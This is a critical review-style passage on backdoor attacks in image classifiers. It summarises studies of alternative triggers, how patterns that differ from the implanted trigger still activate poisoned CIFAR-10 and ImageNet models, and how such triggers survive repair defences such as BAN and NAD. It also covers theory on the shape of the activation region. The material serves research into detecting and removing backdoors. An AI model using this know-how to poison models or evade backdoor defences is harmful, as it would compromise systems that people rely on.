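In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) searched for small patterns that worked on every class. They poisoned CIFAR-10 models with a 3-by-3-pixel trigger at random positions, then ran the search from different random starting points. The recovered triggers differed a lot between runs and formed a continuous set. Many had a higher ASR than the original trigger.

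A single recovered trigger is only one point in that set, so the team trained networks to generate many. Each generator turns random numbers into a 3-by-3 pattern. Its training rewards patterns that raise the model's average probability for the target class above a threshold β. It also rewards variety, so that the generator produces the full range of working patterns instead of repeating one. The generator should therefore cover the activation region defined earlier, with the model's confidence in place of the ASR and β as the threshold. As expected, the range of generated patterns grew when the team lowered β from 0.9 to 0.8 and then to 0.5, and each wider range mostly contained the narrower one.

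The main experiments used black and white triggers of nine pixels, which allow 512 patterns. Qiao and colleagues reduced these to 51 by treating rotations, mirror images and colour inversions as the same, and trained one backdoored model for each. The search for a single trigger often returned a pattern that looked little like the original, even though both worked.

For a checkerboard trigger, the generator found the checkerboard, its inverse (black and white swapped), and some patterns in between. The inverse may be closer to a near-copy than it looks, because a 3-by-3 checkerboard moved one pixel sideways matches six of the nine pixels of the inverse in the original position. This network trained on checkerboards at random positions, so a detector that ignores small shifts would also respond to much of the inverse.

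In the plot, the working patterns for the checkerboard fall into separate clusters. This is weak evidence that the activation region has separate parts, because the plotting method squeezes 27 dimensions into two and can exaggerate gaps. A direct test would have taken little compute, since running all 512 black and white patterns through one model on 2,000 images takes about a million classifications. It would have given the exact share of those patterns that work, but Qiao and colleagues report no such count.

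Their control for adversarial patterns is fairly strong. They ran the same search on all ten classes of each backdoored model, with the same nine-pixel limit. The generated triggers had an average ASR above 94.3% for the true target in all 51 models, and below 5.8% for the other nine classes. Ordinary weaknesses of the network could explain this difference only if they were almost entirely confined to the target class.

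The target was always class 0, which is "aeroplane" in CIFAR-10. If aeroplanes were an unusually easy class to reach with nine pixels, the comparison would exaggerate the role of the backdoor. A search on a model without a backdoor would have settled this. The team's repair method gave similar results in a further test on CIFAR-100 with random targets, so the choice of class probably isn't the explanation.

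Retraining a model on a single recovered trigger left the original trigger with an ASR of 2.4% to 51.4%, compared with 5.9% or less after retraining on many generated triggers with the best threshold. Teaching a model to ignore one working pattern therefore doesn't reliably teach it to ignore another. However, Qiao and colleagues judged the repairs only by the original trigger, so some of the other patterns may still have worked.

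### Colour patches taken from poisoned classifiers

Sun and colleagues searched for larger patches and had a person choose the patterns. They made a classifier less sensitive to noise, then calculated changes to photographs that would still fool it. When the classifier was backdoored, the altered photographs often contained dense spots of colour. The person cut out one of these spots, or made a plain patch in its colour, and tried it as a trigger on other photographs.

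The classifiers sorted ImageNet photographs into two or five classes, and all the patches were 30 pixels wide. The "hidden trigger" attack in the table uses poisoned images that don't visibly contain the trigger. The figures are ASRs in percent.

| Attack and number of classes | Original trigger | Patch found by a person | Patches from Qiao and colleagues' method | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
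| BadNets, 2 | 91.60 | 98.80 | 65.29 | 20.39 |
| BadNets, 5 | 72.60 | 89.20 | 43.60 | 11.02 |
| Hidden trigger, 2 | 94.00 | 99.80 | 54.92 | 14.93 |
| Hidden trigger, 5 | 74.55 | 82.30 | 50.29 | 14.32 |
| Label-consistent, 2 | 90.00 | 93.80 | 35.90 | 8.23 |
| Label-consistent, 5 | 58.95 | 67.90 | 40.05 | 18.02 |

In every row, a new patch worked more often than the trigger used to implant the backdoor. The margin is probably somewhat too large, because 89.20% is the best of several patches for the five-class BadNets model, and the other rows appear to report the best patch too. The test sets were also small, with 50 photographs for two classes and 200 for five. Qiao and colleagues designed their method for 27 colour values, and a patch of 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700, so the method's lower rates may be due more to the generator than to how many patches work.

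The patches fall between near-copies of the trigger and patterns unlike it. The main trigger was a square of random colours, and a plain patch in one colour looks quite different. But the spots mostly had colours related to the trigger's, so these patches kept some of its colour but not its arrangement. A harder case used a black and white trigger on a classifier that separated pandas from aeroplanes. No clear colour spots appeared, but two noisy patches that looked nothing like the trigger had ASRs of 88.6% and 83.0%, compared with 75.8% for the original trigger.

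The way the team trained the classifiers may have helped other patterns work. For BadNets, they retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, whose earlier layers had been trained on ordinary photographs. Those layers couldn't learn to detect the trigger, so the model had to combine colour and texture features it already had. Any patch that activates the same features will then set off the backdoor. A network trained from scratch on poisoned images could in principle learn a narrower detector.

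Sun and colleagues also used clean models as a control. In a user study, five people with no experience of backdoors applied the method to 50 TrojAI classifiers, some clean and some poisoned. Their patches had an ASR of 97% on the poisoned classifiers and 6% on the clean ones, compared with 8% and 3% for random crops. Patches made from clean ImageNet classifiers also caused few errors. For two clean TrojAI models, the paper reports only that they still classified more than half of the images correctly.

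This comparison doesn't prove that unpoisoned models have no working patches of this size. A 30-by-30 patch has 900 pixels, and Tao and colleagues found patterns of 432 to 822 pixels that worked on most images for single class pairs in an unpoisoned ImageNet model. A stronger search might narrow the gap between 97% and 6%. But a plain colour patch contains almost no calculated detail, so it is less likely than finely tuned noise to be an adversarial pattern that would also work on an unpoisoned model. For simple patches, the comparison is good evidence that the new triggers depend on the poisoning.

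### Searches after a defence has suppressed the trigger

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues asked whether other patterns still activate the backdoor once a defence has stopped the original trigger from working. They poisoned ResNet-18 and VGG-19 models with four attacks: the BadNets white square, the Hello Kitty blend, the WaNet warp and the input-aware attack, which gives each image its own trigger.

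For each image, the search looks for a small change that makes the model choose the target class and also moves the model's internal activations in the direction that the original trigger moves them. The paper calls this the backdoor direction. The table gives results for ResNet-18 before any defence, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 32/255, or about 12.5% of its range. Each cell shows the original trigger's ASR and then the search's success rate, in percent.

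| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.30 / 99.78 | 94.79 / 96.32 | 99.64 / 89.48 |
| Blend | 83.98 / 99.53 | 81.17 / 94.19 | 88.00 / 97.52 |
| WaNet | 60.29 / 100.0 | 53.91 / 98.66 | 86.82 / 96.30 |
| Input-aware | 88.32 / 92.36 | 85.56 / 79.96 | 96.42 / 63.44 |

The team then applied two defences that repair a finished model, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. BAN retrains the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to match the attention patterns of a clean model. The table again gives percentages.

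| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Search after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Search after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
| Blend | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| WaNet | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Input-aware | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

According to the paper's introduction, alternative triggers still succeed more than 90% of the time after defences have reduced the original trigger's success rate to that of random guessing. None of the eight results in the table reaches 90%, and BAN left the input-aware trigger at about twice the random-guessing rate. The 90% claim may refer to a third defence, in which the defender knows the trigger and retrains the model on triggered images with their true labels. The paper shows those results only in charts and describes the new patterns as often highly effective, particularly when larger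 changes are allowed. It also reports that this defence didn't fully remove the input-aware backdoor.

In a reverse experiment, the team retrained models on images from their own search, with the true labels, and then searched again. The retraining gave little protection. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, at the 32/255 limit, the second search still succeeded on at least 99% of images for three of the attacks and on 74% for the input-aware one.

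These patterns clearly differ from the original triggers because they spread faint changes over the whole image, but how faint they look is uncertain. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the perceptual distance LPIPS was 0.127 whether the limit on the changes was 8/255 or 32/255. Raising the limit fourfold should normally have increased the distance, so something other than the visible change may dominate the score.

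### Whether the search uses the backdoor

The objection about clean models applies most strongly to the experiments by Abad and colleagues. Neural Cleanse, Qiao and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues all looked for one pattern that works on many images, but Abad and colleagues calculate a separate change for every image. Their alternative triggers are therefore adversarial examples aimed at a chosen class, and a success rate near 100% on a backdoored model could be no higher than the same search would achieve on a clean one.

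The paper tests honest models, but only with the original triggers. The ASRs were close to the floor, which Abad and colleagues take as confirmation that honest models have no backdoor region. But this result shows only that a white square doesn't trigger an honest model. The main claim depends on a comparison with how often the search would succeed on honest models, which the paper doesn't measure. The tests after BAN and NAD lack this comparison too. A success rate of 81% on a repaired model is evidence of a surviving backdoor only if an honest model with the same retraining scores much lower.

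Abad and colleagues recognise that a standard targeted attack may reach the class by a route unrelated to the backdoor. Their answer is the backdoor direction,

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖,

where μ_trig and μ_clean are the average activations in feature space with and without the trigger. They argue that a change which moves an image along d must be using the backdoor. To check the direction, they took 100 CIFAR-10 images and shifted their activations along it step by step. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the trigger's own displacement, and to nearly 100% at the full displacement.

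This shows that moving along d is enough to produce the target label, but so is moving in any direction that strongly favours the target class. Suppose feature space has two dimensions, one for aeroplane-like shapes and one for the white square, and the aeroplane score is their sum. If the trigger moves an image by 6 in the first dimension and 8 in the second, d is (0.6, 0.8) and the score rises by 14. An adversarial change that moves the image by 14 in the first dimension alone raises the score just as much. The cosine of its angle with d is 0.6, far above the near-zero value expected for unrelated directions in 512 dimensions, so it would look well aligned with the backdoor without using the square's feature.

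The measured alignment can't rule this out. Because the search explicitly rewards alignment, its high scores are partly built in. A standard targeted attack without this reward scored lower on alignment but had a comparable success rate. Abad and colleagues conclude that both methods converge on the backdoor region. But if d largely points towards ordinary features of the target class, any successful attack on that class would show some alignment, with or without a backdoor. (Their theoretical argument that alternative triggers must exist is a separate matter.)

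Two other results in the paper make the backdoor explanation less convincing. First, when an attack could push images into any wrong class, they rarely ended up in the backdoor's target class. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, this happened only 1.03% of the time, so the backdoor hadn't made the target class unusually close to most images. Second, models with stronger backdoors don't seem to be more vulnerable to calculated noise. With the smaller limit of 8/255, the standard targeted attack succeeded on 97% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images for three of the backdoors, but on only 22% for the input-aware one, even though its own trigger had an ASR of 88%. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on the WaNet model, whose trigger had an ASR of just 60%.

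Two more runs of the same search would show how much the backdoor contributes. One would target each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes in the backdoored models, as Qiao and colleagues did with their small patches. The other would target the original class in clean models, replacing d with the direction that separates genuine photographs of that class from the rest. If the success rates were similar in all three cases, the search would be exploiting weaknesses that clean models also have. If they were much lower in the two new runs, there would be far stronger evidence that the backdoor has many dissimilar triggers.

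## What theory says about the shape of the activation region

Experiments test a limited number of triggers, so any claim about untested ones relies on an assumption about the shape of the activation region. The simplest assumption is a ball around the training trigger, where any pattern close enough to that trigger activates the backdoor. Another is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a trigger can be arbitrarily strong and still work. The third is a region in feature space that many dissimilar pixel patterns can reach.

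No published theorem proves any of these pictures for the networks in the experiments. Some of the theory covers only whether a network can learn a trigger, not how it responds to near-copies of that trigger.

### A ball, a half-space and a region in feature space

Let p₀ be the change that the training trigger makes to an image's pixels, and p the change that some other pattern makes. In the ball picture, the other pattern works if its distance from the training trigger is less than a radius r:

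‖p − p₀‖ < r.

In the half-space picture, every pixel has a weight, and the pattern works if the weighted changes add up to more than the true class's lead, b:

w · p > b.

Here w · p is the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by its weight. For the training trigger at strength s, p = s · p₀, so the condition becomes s > b/(w · p₀). This threshold explained most of the opacity experiments.

With more than two classes, the target class must outscore each of the others, which adds one condition of this kind per class. The region where all the conditions hold is often shaped like a cone that widens as the trigger gets stronger. A faint trigger barely meets every condition, so a small distortion can make it fail one, while stronger triggers tolerate larger distortions.

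In the feature-space view, a pattern activates the backdoor if the network's features for the changed image fall in some region R. This does not directly limit what the pattern looks like. The table compares the three predictions.

| Pattern | Ball in pixel space | Half-space in pixel space | Region in feature space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fainter copy | Works until it is too far from the original | Works above a threshold | Works if the features still reach R |
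| Stronger copy | Fails beyond the radius | Always works | Usually works, but may overshoot R |
| Shifted copy | Often fails, since small shifts are large in pixel distance | Works if it still covers pixels with high weights | Works if the features don't depend on position |
| Unrelated pattern | Fails | Works if its weighted sum is large enough | Works if it produces similar features |

The opacity experiments show that, for at least some backdoors, the activation region is not a ball centered on the training trigger. A model trained on a white square at 30% opacity responded to an opaque square every time. On a black background, the opaque square differs from the training trigger by 0.7 at each pixel, while an image with no square differs by only 0.3. Any ball centered on the training trigger that contains the opaque square would therefore also contain the clean image.

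The half-space explains this result, but not why some photo filters and warps stopped working when they were too strong. The third picture fits those failures, but it would fit almost any result, because it makes no prediction until someone has measured how the features respond.

The second and third pictures are related. In a typical classifier, the last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features, so the points it assigns to one class form an intersection of half-spaces in feature space. The earlier layers are nonlinear, so the set of images assigned to that class can have curved edges or several separate parts.

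### Proofs for linear models

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* derives a half-space for linear models, which choose between two classes according to whether a weighted sum of the inputs is positive. The paper assumes that the data in each class follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). The attacker adds a trigger to some training examples from the non-target class and changes their labels. If the test trigger has strength s, the attack success rate is

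ASR = Φ((s · h_v − h_μ)/σ).

Here h_v is the model's learned weight along the trigger direction, h_μ is the true class's average lead on clean examples, and σ is the spread of the scores. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(2) is 97.7%.

Suppose that h_v is 8, h_μ is 2 and σ is 1. Then the ASR is 2.3% without a trigger, 11.5% at a strength of 0.1, 50% at 0.25 and 97.7% at 0.5. The ASR never falls as strength increases, because a stronger trigger only adds to the target's score. In a linear model, the same formula applies to any other pattern if s · h_v is replaced with that pattern's weighted sum. A shifted or unrelated pattern therefore activates the backdoor if its sum is large enough.

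The weight h_v depends on the training strength α. For squared loss, a common way of scoring errors, the paper proves that it approximately follows

h_v = Aα/(B + Cα²),

where A, B and C are positive numbers that depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the training settings. The weight rises at first, peaks where α² = B/C and then falls. With A = 16 and B = C = 1, for example, it is 8 at α = 1 but only about 3.8 at both α = 0.25 and α = 4. If the lead and spread stay as before, a test trigger of strength 0.5 has an ASR of 97.7% in the first model and about 45% in the other two.

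The two weak models fail for different reasons. At α = 0.25, the training trigger was too faint for the model to learn much from it. At α = 4, the trigger was so strong that a small weight was enough to fit the poisoned examples, and with that weight a fainter test trigger has little effect. For large α, h_v is roughly inversely proportional to the training strength, as the threshold model for the white square also assumed.

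These results cover only near-copies that are fainter or stronger than the original trigger. They also assume that the trigger direction is nearly unrelated to the difference between the two classes, which is plausible for a small patch in a corner. To check the results on a real network, the team trained ResNet-18 models on two CIFAR-10 classes with a 2-by-2-pixel trigger. Over 25 runs, the ASR again peaked at a moderate training strength. Because the team kept the test strength fixed, this check supports the claim about training strength but doesn't test whether a given model always responds better to stronger triggers. The evidence for that comes from the opacity grids.

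### Which triggers a model can learn

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* that a larger trigger makes an attack more successful. This is compatible with *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, though it seems to contradict it, because Wang and colleagues use the same trigger in training and testing, so both get stronger together, whereas *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* strengthens only the training trigger.

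Their theory also has two classes, and the attacker adds the same change to every poisoned input. An attack counts as successful if, as training data increase, the model's error on both clean and triggered data shrinks as fast as the error of a model trained without poison. The main obstacle is overlap between clean and triggered data, because the model can't fit the conflicting labels where both often appear.

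The upper bound on the error measures overlap as the chance that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger direction. For a trigger of length 8 and normally distributed data, this chance is about 32% if the standard deviation in that direction is 2, but only about 0.006% if it is 0.5. A trigger of a given length is therefore much easier to learn in a direction where clean data vary little.

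Two further theorems turn this into limits on size:

- If the data follow a Gaussian distribution that varies in every direction, the best direction is the one with the least variance. The squared length of the trigger then has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples. Going from 50,000 examples to 5 million would require a trigger about 19% longer, other things being equal.
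- If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger in that direction can be as small as the attacker likes.

The second theorem could explain why triggers that people can't see can work, because ordinary photographs fill only a small part of pixel space. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* also finds that triggers are most effective in low-variance directions, although it models training differently.

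For these results, Wang and colleagues assume that clean data become rarer with distance from the class average and that poisoning doesn't slow the learning method's improvement with more data. They tested the effect of trigger size on real networks by raising a square's brightness from 1 to 30 out of 255. At 30, ResNet models gave the attacker's label to 99% of triggered images on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

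The theorems limit the error only on clean inputs and on inputs with the exact trigger, so they don't cover near-copies. Like the BadNets results, they don't show how a model responds to a half-strength trigger.

### Stable predictions around triggered images

In *Backdoor Smoothing* (2020), Grosse, Lee and colleagues measured part of the region around triggered images instead of proving a theorem about it. They made 250 copies of each test image, added different random noise to each copy and recorded the predicted classes. They then computed the entropy of the predicted labels, which is 0 if all 250 copies get the same label.

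Predictions were much more stable around images with a working trigger than around clean ones. A pattern that the network hadn't trained on did not have this effect. Predictions also tended to be more stable, with lower average entropy, when the attack success rate (ASR) was higher. The correlation between average entropy and ASR was −0.77 across 17 cases on CIFAR-10 and −0.58 across 79 cases on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

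The contrast with clean images may be larger than usual on CIFAR-10, where Grosse and colleagues stopped training early, leaving clean accuracy at around 60%. Noise changes a network's predictions on clean images more easily when its confidence in those predictions is low.

This result concerns one type of near-copy, since the noise changes the trigger along with the rest of the image. Random noise is a poor test of whether the activation region is a ball. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image typically moves the image a distance of about 5.5, while removing a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels from a black background moves it √27, or about 5.2. A ball around the triggered image wide enough to include the noisy copies would therefore also include the image without its trigger.

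The half-space does not have this problem. If the patch stops working at half opacity, the image would have to move 2.6 in the direction that fades the patch to cross the boundary. Random noise typically moves it only about 0.1 in that direction, so it will almost never cross, even though the noise's total length is greater than 2.6.

Patterns that nobody implanted can also make predictions stable. Grosse and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on clean and backdoored networks, and the patterns it found made predictions similarly stable. Results for universal perturbations, which are calculated changes that cause errors on many images, were inconclusive. A stable neighbourhood therefore shows that a pattern dominates the prediction, but not that anyone trained the network to respond to it.

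### The backdoor direction

If many patterns can dominate a prediction, they may have something in common in feature space. Abad and colleagues (2026) use the backdoor direction, the normalised difference between the average features of triggered and clean images. The model still predicted the target label when they moved images 1.5 times as far along this direction as the trigger does, so the activation region behaved like a half-space over that range.

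An average can misrepresent the individual images. Suppose a trigger moves half the images 6 units along one feature and the other half 8 units along a second. The average movement is 3 units along the first feature and 4 along the second, but no image moves in that direction. This matters little if a white square has much the same effect on every image. It could matter more for the input-aware attack, which gives each image its own trigger.

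Abad and colleagues also describe the features of clean images as a cloud, which is thin in the backdoor direction once genuine members of the target class are excluded. The trigger shifts the whole cloud along that direction. This direction resembles the low-variance directions in the two statistical papers, except that here the network has learned the features instead of receiving them as data.

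This picture could explain why a repair might stop the original trigger but not others. Suppose the target score rises by 2 points for each unit of movement along the backdoor direction, and the trigger moves an image's features by 6 units, adding 12 points. A repair might change the earlier layers so that the trigger moves the features by only 1 unit and adds 2 points. If the last layer still adds 2 points per unit, any other pattern that moves the features by 6 units still adds 12. Abad and colleagues suggest this interpretation of their results but haven't proved it.

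### Why alternative triggers exist

Abad and colleagues present the existence of alternative triggers as an unavoidable result of backdoor training. Their argument combines the robustness assumption, that a realistic trigger survives small disturbances, with their loose definition of an alternative trigger as any different transformation that reaches the same region of feature space. Existence then follows in a few steps:

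1. The backdoor works, so the original trigger takes images into the backdoor region.
2. By the robustness assumption, a sufficiently small change to the triggered image leaves its features in that region.
3. Choose such a change that alters at least one pixel, and treat the trigger and the change together as a new transformation.
4. The new transformation differs from the original and reaches the same region, so it is an alternative trigger by definition.

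This argument is valid, but its conclusion is limited, because the new trigger may be the old one with a single pixel slightly darker, which most people would call a near-copy. The argument also assumes that near-copies work, so it doesn't show that they do.

Patterns that look different from the trigger need a second argument. Abad and colleagues point out that a network compresses images into far fewer numbers, so different pixel changes can produce the same movement in feature space. For example, if a feature adds the brightness of two pixels, brightening either one by 1 raises the feature by 1, so a trigger that brightens the left pixel can be replaced by one that brightens the right.

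The same thing happens on a larger scale in a linear map from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features. At least 2,560 independent directions of pixel change leave the features unchanged, so adding a combination of these changes to the trigger can alter its appearance without altering its effect. Real networks are not linear, and pixel values have limits, so the count is only a rough guide to how much the trigger can vary.

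However, clean networks also compress many images into nearly the same features, so the compression argument can't explain why a backdoored network should have more working patterns than a clean one. It also doesn't guarantee that any one pattern works on many images, because the changes that barely affect a nonlinear network's features may differ from image to image. Abad and colleagues leave such universal patterns to future work.

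### When the region contains the whole target class

The existence argument also depends on which of Abad and colleagues' two definitions of the backdoor region is used. The narrow definition covers only part of the feature space assigned to the target class, while the broad one covers all of it, including genuine members of the class.

Under the broad version, if the target class is "aeroplane", replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of an aeroplane counts as an alternative trigger, because it differs from the white square and takes the image to the right region. The theorem would then be true of every class in every working classifier, with or without a backdoor.

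The broad definition also conflicts with other parts of the paper. Abad and colleagues say that clean models have no backdoor region, but a clean model classifies many images as "aeroplane", so under this definition it would have one. They recommend that defences remove the region itself, which would mean removing the class. They also leave out genuine members of the target class when they describe the thin cloud of clean features, so their description depends on a distinction that the broad definition doesn't make.

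A narrower definition would have to separate the backdoor from ordinary evidence for the target class. One option is to count only the points that non-target images reach when shifted along the backdoor direction with their other features nearly unchanged. That would exclude most real aeroplanes, but it would also make it harder to prove that alternative triggers exist, because a trigger would have to avoid changing the other features.

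### A margin condition for changed triggers

The robustness assumption doesn't specify how much change a trigger can survive. In *Lilith*, Feng and colleagues prove a condition that does, in terms of distances in feature space. It uses four quantities:

- The margin γ is the target's lead over the best other class, measured at the average features of images with the training trigger.
- The shift a is the distance between those average features and the average features of images with the changed trigger.
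- The spread r is the radius around the changed trigger's own average that contains most of its images, say 95% of them.
- The Lipschitz constant L is the most that any class score can change when the features move by one unit.

The changed trigger's reach is a + r. If

2L(a + r) < γ,

it activates the backdoor on at least the share of images that the spread covers, which is 95% here.

The factor of two arises because the target's score can fall while another class's score rises. An image within the spread is at most a + r from the training trigger's average features, so each score can differ from its value at that average by at most L(a + r). The target's lead therefore shrinks by at most 2L(a + r), and the model still predicts the target class if this is less than γ.

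Suppose L is 1, the target scores 9 and the best rival scores 5, so the margin is 4. The reach must be less than 2. If the spread is 0.8, the average features must move by less than 1.2. A trigger that moves them by 1.0 has a reach of 1.8, which leaves the target with at least 7.2 points and any rival with at most 6.8. If the average moves by 1.5, the reach is 2.3 and the theorem gives no guarantee, though the trigger may still work.

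The condition is often stricter than necessary. In a linear last layer, the lead falls fastest along the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. If both vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, their difference has length √2 instead of 2. The allowed reach is then 4/√2, or about 2.83, and the average features may move by about 2.03.

The condition also treats all directions alike, so the theorem guarantees activation only within a ball in feature space, even when the true activation region is much larger. For example, a stronger trigger might move the features 10 units further from the boundary, which would violate the condition by a wide margin but still activate the backdoor.

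The theorem applies to both near-copies and unrelated patterns because it depends only on their features. A corollary is more specific to near-copies. If a change to the trigger moves every image's features by at most e, the average moves by at most e and the spread grows by at most 2e, so the reach grows by at most 3e. With a spread of 0.8 for the training trigger and the same margin as before, any change that moves features by less than 0.4 is safe. The proof bounds feature movement by assuming that features change smoothly with the trigger's settings.

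### The trigger generalisation gap

Feng and colleagues use the trigger generalisation gap to measure how well a backdoor carries over to other triggers. The gap is the ASR of the training trigger minus the average ASR of a set of variants not used in training, or zero if the variants do better. A gap near zero means that the variants work about as well as the original, or better.

In the main setting, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a 1% poisoning rate, the training trigger had an ASR of 99.5%. The table gives results for three sets of variants.

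| Variants | Average ASR (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for the attack | 97.1 | 2.4 |
| Random, from the same limited range | 75.0 | 24.5 |
| From outside that range | 10.1 | 89.4 |

The 2.4-point gap shows that an attacker can find unseen variants that work, but it is weak evidence about a typical variant, because this set was chosen to work. The random set is better evidence about the activation region. Its results also varied considerably between variants, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Another sample that covered the range more evenly had a gap of only 8.1 points. Two unselected samples of the same range should have similar averages, so the paper may leave out a difference in how the team drew them.

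The attack probably fails completely in the last row. Its ASR of 10.1%, which Feng and colleagues describe as close to chance, is about the minimum expected on CIFAR-10 when the test includes images of the target class, although their definition of ASR excludes them. If the test did include them, the other figures are slightly too high, but the differences between the rows remain large.

The gap for selected variants stays small across five datasets, five architectures and three poisoning rates, and the largest in the paper's results is 5.4 points. The paper measures how faint the variants look on a photograph but not how much they resemble the training trigger, so it's unclear how many of them a person would call near-copies.

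### Assumptions not verified on real networks

The gaps are consistent with the margin condition, but they don't test it. Feng and colleagues report no measured margins, spreads or Lipschitz constants that would show whether the inequality held for the variants that worked. A plot of the features shows images with the training trigger and its variants close together, but such plots distort distances. The proofs rest on four assumptions:

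- Class scores change at a limited rate near the triggered images. This is reasonable for most networks, but the limit may be so high that the guarantee covers almost nothing.
- The features of images with the training trigger form a compact group with a positive margin. Feng and colleagues describe this as a property that an attack should aim for, not one that poisoning always produces.
- The trigger and the features change smoothly with the trigger's settings. For a patch with sharp edges, even a one-pixel shift is a large change in pixel values, so the corollary may offer no useful guarantee for it.
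- Measurements on one network carry over to another with a limited error. An attacker who can't inspect the victim's network needs this, and the paper calls it an abstraction, not a universal guarantee. The main theorem doesn't depend on it.

Someone with access to a backdoored ResNet-18 could check the condition for ordinary near-copies. The last layer is linear, so its weights give the Lipschitz constant. They could then run a few thousand test images with the square faded, enlarged or moved to measure the margin, the shifts and the spreads, along with the ASR for comparison. If the condition covered only copies at 95% opacity while the backdoor worked down to 50%, it would be correct but of little practical use.
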